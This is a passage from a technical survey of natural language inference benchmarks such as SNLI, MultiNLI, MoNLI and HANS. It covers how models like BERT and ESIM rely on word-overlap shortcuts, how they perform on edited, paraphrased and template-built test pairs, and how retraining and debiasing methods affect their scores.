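BERT can learn the reversal from suitable examples. Geiger and colleagues trained it further on about 1,000 negated pairs involving things like instruments, food and trees, then tested it on 200 others involving dogs, buildings and balls. BERT scored 90.0 percent on the new nouns and still scored 90.5 percent on SNLI. ESIM reached 96.2 percent on the new nouns, but its SNLI score fell to 56.9 percent.

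SNLI contributed little to this success. A BERT that went from pretraining to the negated pairs without any SNLI training got 96.7 percent, while one with no pretraining got 62.3. BERT seems to have learned the relations between nouns mostly from ordinary text.

### What happens inside the retrained BERT

A model could pass MoNLI without following the steps a person would expect. Geiger and colleagues wrote those steps as a short program that finds which noun is broader, reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result. They then asked whether BERT stores the relation between the nouns and uses it to choose a label.

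They first used probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. The probes could predict the relation between the nouns from most of the places they checked. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it.

To test whether BERT uses the relation between the two nouns, the researchers moved internal vectors from one sentence pair to another. For example, in a negated pair where "trees" becomes "elms", a narrower noun, the right answer is entailment. While BERT processes this pair, the researchers replace one vector with the vector from the same place in a run on a different pair, where "pugs" becomes "dogs", a broader noun. If that vector holds the relation between the nouns, BERT should now treat the second noun as broader, reverse the relation because of the "not", and answer neutral. If the two pairs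 have the same relation, the answer should stay the same.

Geiger and colleagues chose the most promising of 36 places in the network, the third layer's vector for the replaced noun in the hypothesis. They ran the experiment there for every pair of MoNLI examples, about 7 million in all, and searched for groups of examples within which every exchange had the effect the program predicts. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If exchanges affected the answer at random, even one group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely.

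This is direct evidence that BERT carries out the right steps for some sentences. But the 98 examples are less than 4 percent of MoNLI and involve only 13 of its 69 narrower nouns. BERT could carry out these steps for more sentences, since the search was not exhaustive and BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences. Geiger and colleagues ran the experiment only on the BERT that had trained on negated pairs, not on the SNLI-trained BERT that scored 2.2 percent.

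A network that answers wrongly may still represent a "not" internally. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that several language models do much worse on prompts with a negation than on the same prompts without one, even though the negation changes their internal states. Those prompts were not inference pairs, but something similar could be true of BERT.

### Edits that change the label

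MoNLI isolates one logical rule, whereas Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) let crowd workers choose what to change. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, they sampled 2,500 SNLI pairs and asked workers to edit one sentence of each pair just enough to make a different label correct. Workers edited each hypothesis twice and each premise twice, once for each of the other two labels.

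The premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" contradicts the hypothesis "The man has no glasses". Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" makes the pair an entailment, and changing it to "The man wears bifocals" makes it neutral. In another pair, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. Replacing "woman" with "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral.

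Three other workers checked each edited pair, and the team discarded about 9 percent of the data. That left 800 test pairs with an edited premise and 800 with an edited hypothesis. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on different mixtures of original and edited pairs:

| Training data | Original test pairs (%) | Edited premise (%) | Edited hypothesis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,670 pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
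| Edited premises, 3,300 | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| Edited hypotheses, 3,300 | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Both kinds of edit, 6,600 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Original and both kinds of edit, 8,300 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Original, 8,300 | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Original, about 500,000 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

In the last row, a BERT model scores 90.4 percent on the original pairs. Its accuracy drops by 36 points when workers edit the premise and by 16 points when they edit the hypothesis.

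Clues in the hypothesis probably explain much of that difference. When a worker edits only the premise, the give-away words stay and now point to the wrong label. Each of these hypotheses appears in two test pairs, with the two labels that it did not have in SNLI. A hypothesis-only model must give the same answer both times. If it predicts the old label it gets both pairs wrong, and otherwise it gets exactly one right. A model that guesses 69 percent of the original labels should therefore score

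(1 − 0.69) / 2 = 15.5 percent

on pairs with an edited premise. Kaushik and colleagues' hypothesis-only LSTM, which gets 69.0 percent on SNLI, scored 15.4. On pairs with an edited hypothesis it scored 53.2, so workers who rewrote hypotheses left many of the usual clues.

BERT's 54.3 percent is well above 15.5 and also above 50, the highest score possible without using the premise. When the SNLI training data grew from 8,300 to about 500,000 pairs, BERT gained 12.6 points on the original pairs and 9.7 on those with an edited premise, while the hypothesis-only model lost 5 points on the edited-premise pairs. Most of what BERT learned from the extra data must therefore have been about relating the two sentences, though it still scored far lower on the edited-premise pairs than on the original ones.

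A lower score was to be expected anyway, because some of the edited pairs have doubtful labels. In one, a man walks away from his friend, and "The man was walking to meet a friend" is labeled a contradiction, though he might be on his way to another friend. Even BERT models trained on edited premises got only about 65 percent of such pairs right, although they had just a few thousand training examples. RoBERTa scored 73 percent on the premises that Srikanth and Rudinger edited themselves in 2022, which may reflect cleaner edits, a stronger model or both.

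Edits made by a program lead to a similar drop. In *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025), the accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained network, fell from 89.8 percent on SNLI to 74.9 percent when a program rewrote the hypotheses to change the label.

With 8,300 training pairs, a model trained on a mixture of original and edited pairs scored 20 points higher on edited premises than one trained on original pairs alone, but 4 points lower on the original test. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) tested whether such training makes models better at inference in general. RoBERTa trained on the same mixture did no better on MultiNLI than RoBERTa trained on equally many ordinary SNLI pairs. One reason may be that minimal edits repeat most of the original wording. The mixture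 contained only about 70 percent as many different two-, three- and four-word sequences as the ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited pairs for testing.

### Rewordings that should change nothing

A model should also keep its answer when an edit doesn't change the meaning. *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (2024) replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms from WordNet. ELECTRA-small's accuracy fell from 89.9 to 72.5 percent. The drop is hard to interpret because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and a program can easily pick one for the wrong sense. The researchers reviewed the sentences for grammar and coherence, but a coherent sentence can still mean something different from the original.

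Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, had a language model write five paraphrases of each hypothesis. They kept a paraphrase h′ only if the inference model under test predicted that it entailed the original hypothesis h and that h entailed it. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs and found 99 percent equivalent. If the model changes its answer when h′ replaces h, that answer is inconsistent with its other predictions. A model that predicts that the premise entails h, and that h entails h′, should also predict that the premise entails h′.

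Among the SNLI pairs that a model had first answered correctly, between 13 and 24 percent had at least one paraphrase that changed its answer. For the larger RoBERTa the figure was 15.0 percent. It had got 86.4 percent of the original pairs right, so it was right about all six versions of

0.864 × (1 − 0.150) ≈ 73.5 percent

of them. The average paraphrase does less damage than this suggests, because one change in five is enough for a pair to count as a failure. The share of single paraphrases that change RoBERTa's answer must lie between 3 percent, if each failure involves only one of the five, and 15 percent, if it involves all of them.

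These models had trained on MultiNLI, not SNLI, so a model fine-tuned on SNLI might change fewer of its answers on SNLI's captions. It would probably still change some, since these models changed between 11 and 17 percent of their correct answers on MultiNLI's own pairs.

Accuracy alone cannot reveal this kind of instability. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) proposes measuring the probability that a model is either right on two phrasings of the same problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's phrasings that the model gets right, this consistency is the average over problems of

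θ² + (1 − θ)²

Two models can both have 80 percent accuracy but differ in consistency. One gets the same four in five problems right however they are phrased, so its consistency is 100 percent, and its errors reflect gaps in what it can infer. The other gets 80 percent of the phrasings of every problem right, so its errors depend on wording. Its consistency is 68 percent, the chance that two phrasings are both right (0.64) or both wrong (0.04).

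### Splitting a hypothesis into separate claims

A hypothesis often makes several claims at once, and a model's label for the whole hypothesis should be consistent with its labels for the individual claims. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split SNLI hypotheses into atoms, which are short sentences that each make one claim. For example, one premise is about a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". Its atoms include "There are two people", "There are two people who are men" and "The method of cutting grass is by hand". The premise entails the first and contradicts the other two.

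Srikanth and Rudinger count a model as consistent on a pair if its answers obey these rules:

- If it answers entailment for the whole hypothesis, it must answer entailment for every atom.
- If it answers contradiction, it must answer contradiction for at least one atom.
- If it answers neutral, it must answer neutral for at least one atom and contradiction for none.

They tested six language models on 1,000 SNLI test pairs, with twelve solved SNLI examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning. Each model first decided which atoms really followed from the hypothesis, and only those counted. In the table, the last column is the product of a model's accuracy and its consistency on the pairs it got right:

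| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistent (%) | Right and consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 75.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 72.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 74.4 | 66.0 |

GPT-4o-mini has the highest accuracy, but GPT-4o gives more answers that are both correct and consistent. All six models are less consistent on the pairs they get wrong, so inconsistency is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. For Llama-3-8B, consistency drops from 88.2 percent on correct answers to 41.2 percent on incorrect ones.

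Some of the inconsistency may come from the test rather than the models. The atoms are often stilted ("There is a method of cutting grass"), and the rule for contradiction is slightly too strict. Suppose the premise is that only one of two brothers is swimming, and the hypothesis is that both are. The atoms are that the older brother is swimming and that the younger one is. The premise contradicts the hypothesis, but either atom could be true on its own. Such cases are probably rare in photo captions, so they are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

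Fine-tuned models give a milder result. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, split the whole SNLI test set into atoms and used much the same rules to combine the answers on the atoms from four models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The best model scored 92.4 percent on whole hypotheses and 91.7 percent when it judged them atom by atom, and the other three also lost less than a point. Huang describes performance on atoms as "substantially worse", which these numbers don't support.

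However, 89.2 percent of the hypotheses contain only one atom by Huang's method, so splitting them changes little. The best model's accuracy fell by 0.73 points, or about 72 pairs. If all of those pairs were among the 1,057 whose hypotheses have several atoms, its accuracy on that group fell by nearly 7 points. The number of atoms also depends on how finely one splits a hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger, for example, got six atoms from "two men cut grass by hand".

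Huang also trained small models on atoms instead of whole hypotheses. The largest gain was on hypotheses with three atoms, where one model's accuracy rose from 76.5 to 86.6 percent. The test set has only 149 of these, so the gain amounts to 15 pairs. On the 25 hypotheses with four atoms, the same model's accuracy fell from 88 to 72 percent, a loss of 4 pairs.

Most SNLI pairs seem to need very little sentence structure. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, reduced both sentences to triples such as "girl CapableOf play" and added related facts from a database of common knowledge. A classifier given only the triples scored 89.7 percent on SNLI, 1.9 points less than the same network with the original text. On Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, removing the text lowered accuracy by 9 to 14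 points. These results suggest that a model can nearly reach 90 percent on SNLI without the finer details of wording that a harder test depends on. The 89.7 percent doesn't show that the classifier compares the two sentences properly, because triples for the hypothesis can still contain words that give away the label.

### Are the edited pairs too unusual to count?

A defender of SNLI scores could reply that edited test sets are full of things people rarely write. Of SNLI's roughly 570,000 pairs, 38 have a negation in both sentences, so we would expect fewer than one among the 10,000 test pairs. Getting one such pair wrong would lower BERT's score by about a hundredth of a percentage point, so its scores of 90.8 percent on SNLI and 2.2 percent on negated MoNLI pairs don't conflict.

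*ScoNe* (2023) and *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) both cite surveys by Md Mosharaf Hossain and colleagues, who found that inference benchmarks contain few negations and that deleting many of them would not change the label.

A small experiment further supports the defender. *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details using a Small Adversarial Training Set* (2024) reports that an SNLI-trained ELECTRA-small scored only 62 percent on specially built pairs of nearly identical sentences. On SNLI's own test set, it correctly labeled 91.2 percent of the contradictions with the most similar wording, so the weakness hardly showed on the sentences that SNLI's workers wrote.

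This reply supports the claim that a model is accurate on new pairs like SNLI's, but not the claim that its ability transfers to other kinds of writing. Captions seldom mention what isn't in a photograph, while other writing uses negation more often. In MultiNLI, about 4 percent of pairs have a negation in both sentences, roughly 600 times the share in SNLI.

Rarity doesn't excuse the failures either, if the claim is that the model works out how two sentences are related. Someone who knows what "not" means doesn't need to have seen it in photo captions before. BERT's pretraining text contained plenty of negation, but neither that nor the 18,000 doubly negated pairs in MultiNLI helped. Rare combinations are useful here because a model can't have memorized the answers, the way ESIM seems to have done for colors.

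The reply also doesn't apply to the tests whose edits are ordinary. Kaushik and colleagues' workers mostly swapped one everyday action, object or detail for another, and Arakelyan and colleagues' paraphrases added nothing unusual. BERT's 54.3 percent accuracy on edited premises is easier to defend by questioning the labels than by calling the edits rare.

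## Template-built tests and what retraining changes

DAM's errors on the pairs with one replaced word suggested that its predictions depend on how many words the two sentences share. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test that any model relying on shared words must fail. "Heuristic" here means roughly "shortcut".

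### Three shortcuts

HANS targets three rules that a model might learn in place of inference. Each makes a wrong prediction on the pair shown:

| Shortcut | The premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
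| Constituent | any complete clause or phrase inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

A constituent is a group of words that forms a grammatical unit. "The artist slept" is a constituent of its premise, but "the actor danced" is not a constituent of its own, because the doctor is the one who danced.

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each of the 30 templates with 1,000 different sets of words, producing 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns, such as doctors, lawyers and senators, that could all plausibly do or undergo the actions. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" without using the premise.

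HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in its examples. "The actor was helped by the judge" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but doesn't rule it out. A model's neutral and contradiction answers both count as non-entailment.

### Scores by correct label

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. One of them, SPINN, builds up its vector for a sentence phrase by phrase, following the grammatical structure. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the HANS pairs divided by correct label and by shortcut:

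| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time. Always giving that answer scores 50 percent on HANS overall, so a score near 50 usually comes from this bias rather than random guessing. BERT averaged about 55 percent. It was right on 39 percent of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

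Some HANS sentences are hard for people too, for example "The senators paid in the office danced", in which somebody paid the senators. Crowd workers averaged 76 percent, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the roughly half who failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97 percent. A preference for "entailment" explains the models' errors but not those of the crowd workers, who were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75 percent) and non-entailed ones (77 percent).

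### What follows for SNLI

None of these models were trained on SNLI. McCoy and colleagues expect models trained on any dataset with crowd-written hypotheses to fail in the same way, because crowd workers rarely write a false or uncertain hypothesis using only the premise's words. They counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right for 89 percent of the pairs it applies to. It is right for about 96 percent on SNLI, according to Gururangan and colleagues' figures.

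Training on SNLI therefore favors the shortcut at least as much. This is a good reason to expect SNLI-trained models to fail on HANS, but it isn't a measurement. A low score would also be harder to interpret, because McCoy and colleagues checked only that HANS's verbs were common in MultiNLI, not in photo captions.

### Adding "and true is true"

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) started with pairs that a strong LSTM model had got wrong on MultiNLI. They attributed 29 percent of the errors to misleading word overlap and 13 percent to negation words, then automatically generated tests for these and other causes.

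Three of the tests add a statement that is always true, so the correct label stays the same. One adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, another adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the third adds "and true is true" to the premise five times. The remaining tests replace a word with its opposite, introduce a spelling mistake, or involve quantities.

The LSTM model scored 74.2 percent on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, 47.2 percent on the overlap test, which adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and 39.5 percent on the negation test, which adds "and false is not true". Naik and colleagues had expected the "not" to make models predict "contradiction" more often, but all the models predicted "neutral" more often, probably because the extra words made the sentences less alike. The negation test thus seems to have measured mostly the same reliance on shared words as the overlap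 test.

### Is the model or the training data at fault?

A model may fail such a test because it can't learn to handle the sentences, or because nothing in its training data required it to. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They take a model that has finished its normal training, train it a little more on examples from the challenge set, and then test it on new examples from both datasets. They tried this with ESIM and DAM, trained on MultiNLI, and five of Naik and colleagues' tests:

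| Result of the extra training | Suggested explanation | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score catches up and the original score holds | The original training data lacked variety | Overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model can't adapt | Spelling mistakes, long premises |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, or one has patterns of its own | Quantities |

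On the overlap and negation tests, 100 examples were enough for ESIM to close more than 90 percent of the gap. ESIM could not adapt to the test with long premises, but this matters little because it had started only 2.5 points below its ordinary score.

ESIM also closed the whole gap on the quantities test after 100 examples, but it is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that 35 percent of the test's hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those are neutral. Three simple rules of this kind score over 80 percent. The retrained model had probably found new shortcuts, and they lowered its score on MultiNLI.

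A similar doubt applies when retraining doesn't lower the original score. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple LSTM on MultiNLI plus a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy on test pairs with the same phrase rose from 51.4 to 68.9 percent, close to its ordinary score. On test pairs with "green is not red" added instead, it scored 49.0 percent. The model had learned to ignore one phrase but not irrelevant truths in general. Raising a challenge score close to the ordinary score through retraining therefore shows that the model could learn to pass the test, but not that it learned what the test was meant to check.

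The results can also depend on the model. After extra training on MoNLI's negated pairs, BERT kept its SNLI score but ESIM lost about 30 points. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that a RoBERTa model trained to draw inferences from tables improved on challenge examples after inoculation but got worse on the original test.

### Training on HANS-like sentences

McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100 percent on every part of HANS, so its earlier failure came mainly from the training data. Its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. DAM still got only 26 percent of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, and lost six points on MultiNLI. Its failure comes partly from its design, which gives it no information about word order.

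BERT might simply have memorized the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues left out six of the 30 at a time and tested the retrained model on those six. The table compares its accuracy on some of them with that of the BERT trained only on MultiNLI:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | MultiNLI only (%) | With other HANS-like pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager | The lawyers advised the manager | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
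| Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors | The banker ran | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | Non-entailment | 50 | 100 |

BERT learned something general about "certainly" and "probably", since it was right on both without having trained on either template. The 3 percent for "because" shows that BERT had replaced one shortcut with its opposite and now rejected nearly all sentences of this form, which also explains the 100 percent for "unless".

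The extra training also helped on another project's test sentences, which compare two things and then swap them. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed examples rose from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones.

### A hundred copies of BERT

All these HANS scores for BERT come from single training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

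| Test | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, non-entailed overlap pairs | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Only those with subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence pairs | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent pairs | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On MultiNLI, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs on average, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs. Yet on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", some copies always wrongly answered that the first sentence entails the second, while another was right two times in three.

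*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and others that the weights of these copies fall into two separate regions of low training error, with higher error between them. The copies that did relatively well on the overlap pairs are in one region, and those that failed badly are in the other. This suggests that the training found two different solutions, and that the failing copies were not just less thoroughly trained.

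This matters more than BERT's low average on HANS for the claim that a high score reflects inference. A test set collected in the same way as the training data contains few pairs on which the two solutions disagree, so both get the same score. MultiNLI accuracy couldn't be used to tell which copies made more use of word order. The same problem should arise on SNLI, where pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut are also rare.

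The variation also means that a single result can mislead. BERT's original score of zero on swapped subjects and objects was at the bottom of the range. But the highest score was only 66 percent, so no copy handled these simple sentences reliably.

### The few pairs that contradict the shortcut

It is surprising that any copy learned to resist the overlap shortcut, since MultiNLI supports it so strongly. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trace this resistance to a small group of training pairs. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs, less than 0.2 percent of MultiNLI, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 261, presumably because they matched words more strictly.

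Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those whose sentences shared the most words. With 6.4 percent removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. Pretraining apparently helps a model learn from a few counterexamples, but the model still needs them.

The counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Someone who stops training when the ordinary score levels off, as is usual, therefore gets a model that relies more on the shortcut. With up to 20 passes, larger and more heavily pretrained models did better on both tests:

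| Model | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Among these models, those with higher MultiNLI scores also score higher on HANS. This partly supports using benchmark scores to compare different models, though the scores don't distinguish between copies of the same model. But more pretraining probably raises both scores, so the correlation doesn't show that MultiNLI measures what HANS does.

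BERT-base's HANS score also depends heavily on the training procedure. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), ten runs with the original, shorter training averaged only 52 percent, and these models labeled 94.7 percent of the pairs "entailment".

Adding SNLI to the training data hardly improves BERT's score on HANS. Tu and colleagues' BERT scored 68.2 percent after training on MultiNLI, SNLI and two paraphrase datasets, and 66.9 percent without SNLI, a difference smaller than the typical variation between runs. SNLI's half a million pairs seem to add little to what BERT learns about sentence structure.

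Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, did the reverse experiment with Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model. After training it on MultiNLI, they trained it further on machine-written pairs selected so that the overlap shortcut was always right. Its accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero. Randomly selected machine-written pairs did not consistently have this effect. The labels in the training data can therefore create the shortcut even in a model trained on far more text than BERT.

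### Training a model to do without the shortcut

Adding counterexamples requires someone to write them. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, instead use the existing data but reduce the reward for learning a known shortcut. They first train a simple "bias-only" model whose only inputs are features of the shortcut. For HANS, these are how many of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, whether they occur in an unbroken run, and how similar the remaining words are.

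They then train the main model together with this one, in a combination that statisticians call a product of experts. If the main model gives label c the probability p(c) and the bias-only model gives it b(c), the combined probability is

p̂(c) = p(c) b(c) / Σₖ p(k) b(k)

The sum over all the labels makes the combined probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the main model to raise the combined probability of the correct label and leaves the bias-only model unchanged. For testing, Clark and colleagues discard the bias-only model and use p alone.

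Suppose a training pair has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" and the label neutral. With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Label | Main model p | Bias-only model b | p × b | Combined p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.964 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| Contradiction | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

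The usual training loss, −ln of the correct label's probability, would be −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.2 for the main model alone but is −ln 0.027 ≈ 3.6 for the combination. The bias-only model favors entailment over neutral by 0.90 to 0.05, so the main model has to assign neutral more than 18 times the probability of entailment to make neutral the most likely combined answer. Training on this pair therefore pushes the main model much harder than usual towards the right answer.

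If the correct label were entailment, the combination would already give it a probability of 96 percent, so the loss would be only about 0.04, compared with 0.51 for the main model alone. The few pairs that contradict the shortcut therefore influence the main model much more than the many that support it.

The method has a justification in probability theory. Write x_b for the information that the shortcut uses and x_r for the rest of the pair. If the two are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

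p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) × p(c | x_b) / p(c)

On MultiNLI the labels are equally common, so p(c) makes no difference. Because the bias-only model already supplies p(c | x_b), training encourages the main model to supply p(c | x_r), the part that doesn't depend on the shortcut.

These are the results for BERT and for an attention model similar to ESIM. "Reweighting", a simpler method, weights each training pair by one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label.

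| Training | ESIM-like: HANS (%) | ESIM-like: MultiNLI (%) | BERT: HANS (%) | BERT: MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.6 | 78.7 | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Product of experts | 53.7 | 76.6 | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Reweighting | 52.9 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 83.5 |

Training BERT with the product of experts raised its HANS score by 5.5 points and lowered its MultiNLI score by 1.3. Reweighting raised the HANS score more and lowered the MultiNLI score less. Part of either gain on HANS may be due to chance, because Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs, and Tu and colleagues' five ordinary BERT runs had a standard deviation of 3.4 points on HANS. An ordinary RoBERTa-base scored higher on both tests than BERT did with either method.

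Another approach is to add training pairs with more varied syntax. Min and colleagues report that a 2020 version of BERT scored 65 percent on HANS with these extra pairs and 57 percent without them. Its MultiNLI score stayed at 84 percent.

The product of experts can also fail when its independence assumption is wrong. Clark and colleagues tested this by adding artificial clues to MultiNLI, with a marker showing whether each clue was reliable. Unreliable clues were random, so the label such a clue pointed to should have received about 33 percent. The main model gave that label only 22.5 percent, because it had learned to cancel out the bias-only model's mistakes.

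To prevent this, they raised b(c) to a power that the main model learns to set for each pair, which adjusts how much the bias-only model affects the prediction. This worked on the artificial clues, but with BERT it raised the HANS score by only 1.6 points.

### Reweighting SNLI itself

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, applied reweighting to SNLI, to counter the clues that reveal the label without the premise. They used BERT to estimate P, the probability of a pair's correct label given only the hypothesis, and gave the pair the weight

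w = 1 / ((1 − ε)P + ε)

The constant ε keeps the weights from becoming extreme. With ε = 0.1, a pair whose hypothesis makes the correct label 90 percent likely gets a weight of 1.1, and one whose hypothesis makes it 10 percent likely gets 5.3. The second pair then appears about five times as often during training.

They trained DIIN and split SNLI's test set into easy and hard items, as Gururangan and colleagues had done:

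| DIIN's training | SNLI test (%) | Easy items (%) | Hard items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.0 | 93.5 | 73.8 |
| Reweighted, ε = 0.1 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, ε = 0.01 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 75.4 |

With ε = 0.1, the gap between easy and hard items shrank from about 20 points to 11. Most of the change came from lower scores on easy items, as one would expect if DIIN had been using the clues to answer some of them. Accuracy on hard items rose by only 2.2 points, so DIIN did not become much better at inference when the clues were less useful.

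Reweighting also gives wrong labels more influence, because some of the pairs with high weights are mislabeled. Training more often on those pairs may account for part of the 3.4 points that DIIN lost on the full test.

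## Do models trained on SNLI succeed on other datasets?

HANS and the edited SNLI pairs each test for a suspected weakness. Researchers have also trained models on one general inference dataset and tested them on another without further training. These tests bear directly on the transfer claim, that a model with a high SNLI score would also get other kinds of inference right.

### Six models and three datasets

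In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six models on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on both, and tested them on SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK. They did not train on SICK because it has only about 10,000 pairs. The models were ESIM, KIM, two LSTM sentence encoders (BiLSTM-max and HBMP), ESIM with word vectors from ELMo (a pretrained LSTM), and the smaller version of BERT.

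| Model | SNLI-trained: SNLI (%) | SNLI-trained: MultiNLI (%) | SNLI-trained: SICK (%) | MultiNLI-trained: MultiNLI (%) | MultiNLI-trained: SNLI (%) | MultiNLI-trained: SICK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.1 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 54.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 47.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 50.9 |
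| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 51.4 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 55.0 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare each model's score on the dataset it was trained on with its score on other datasets. Scores drop by 3.6 to 33.7 points, with an average drop of 24.9. The smallest drop is for BERT trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, and they take this as a sign that training on several genres helps.

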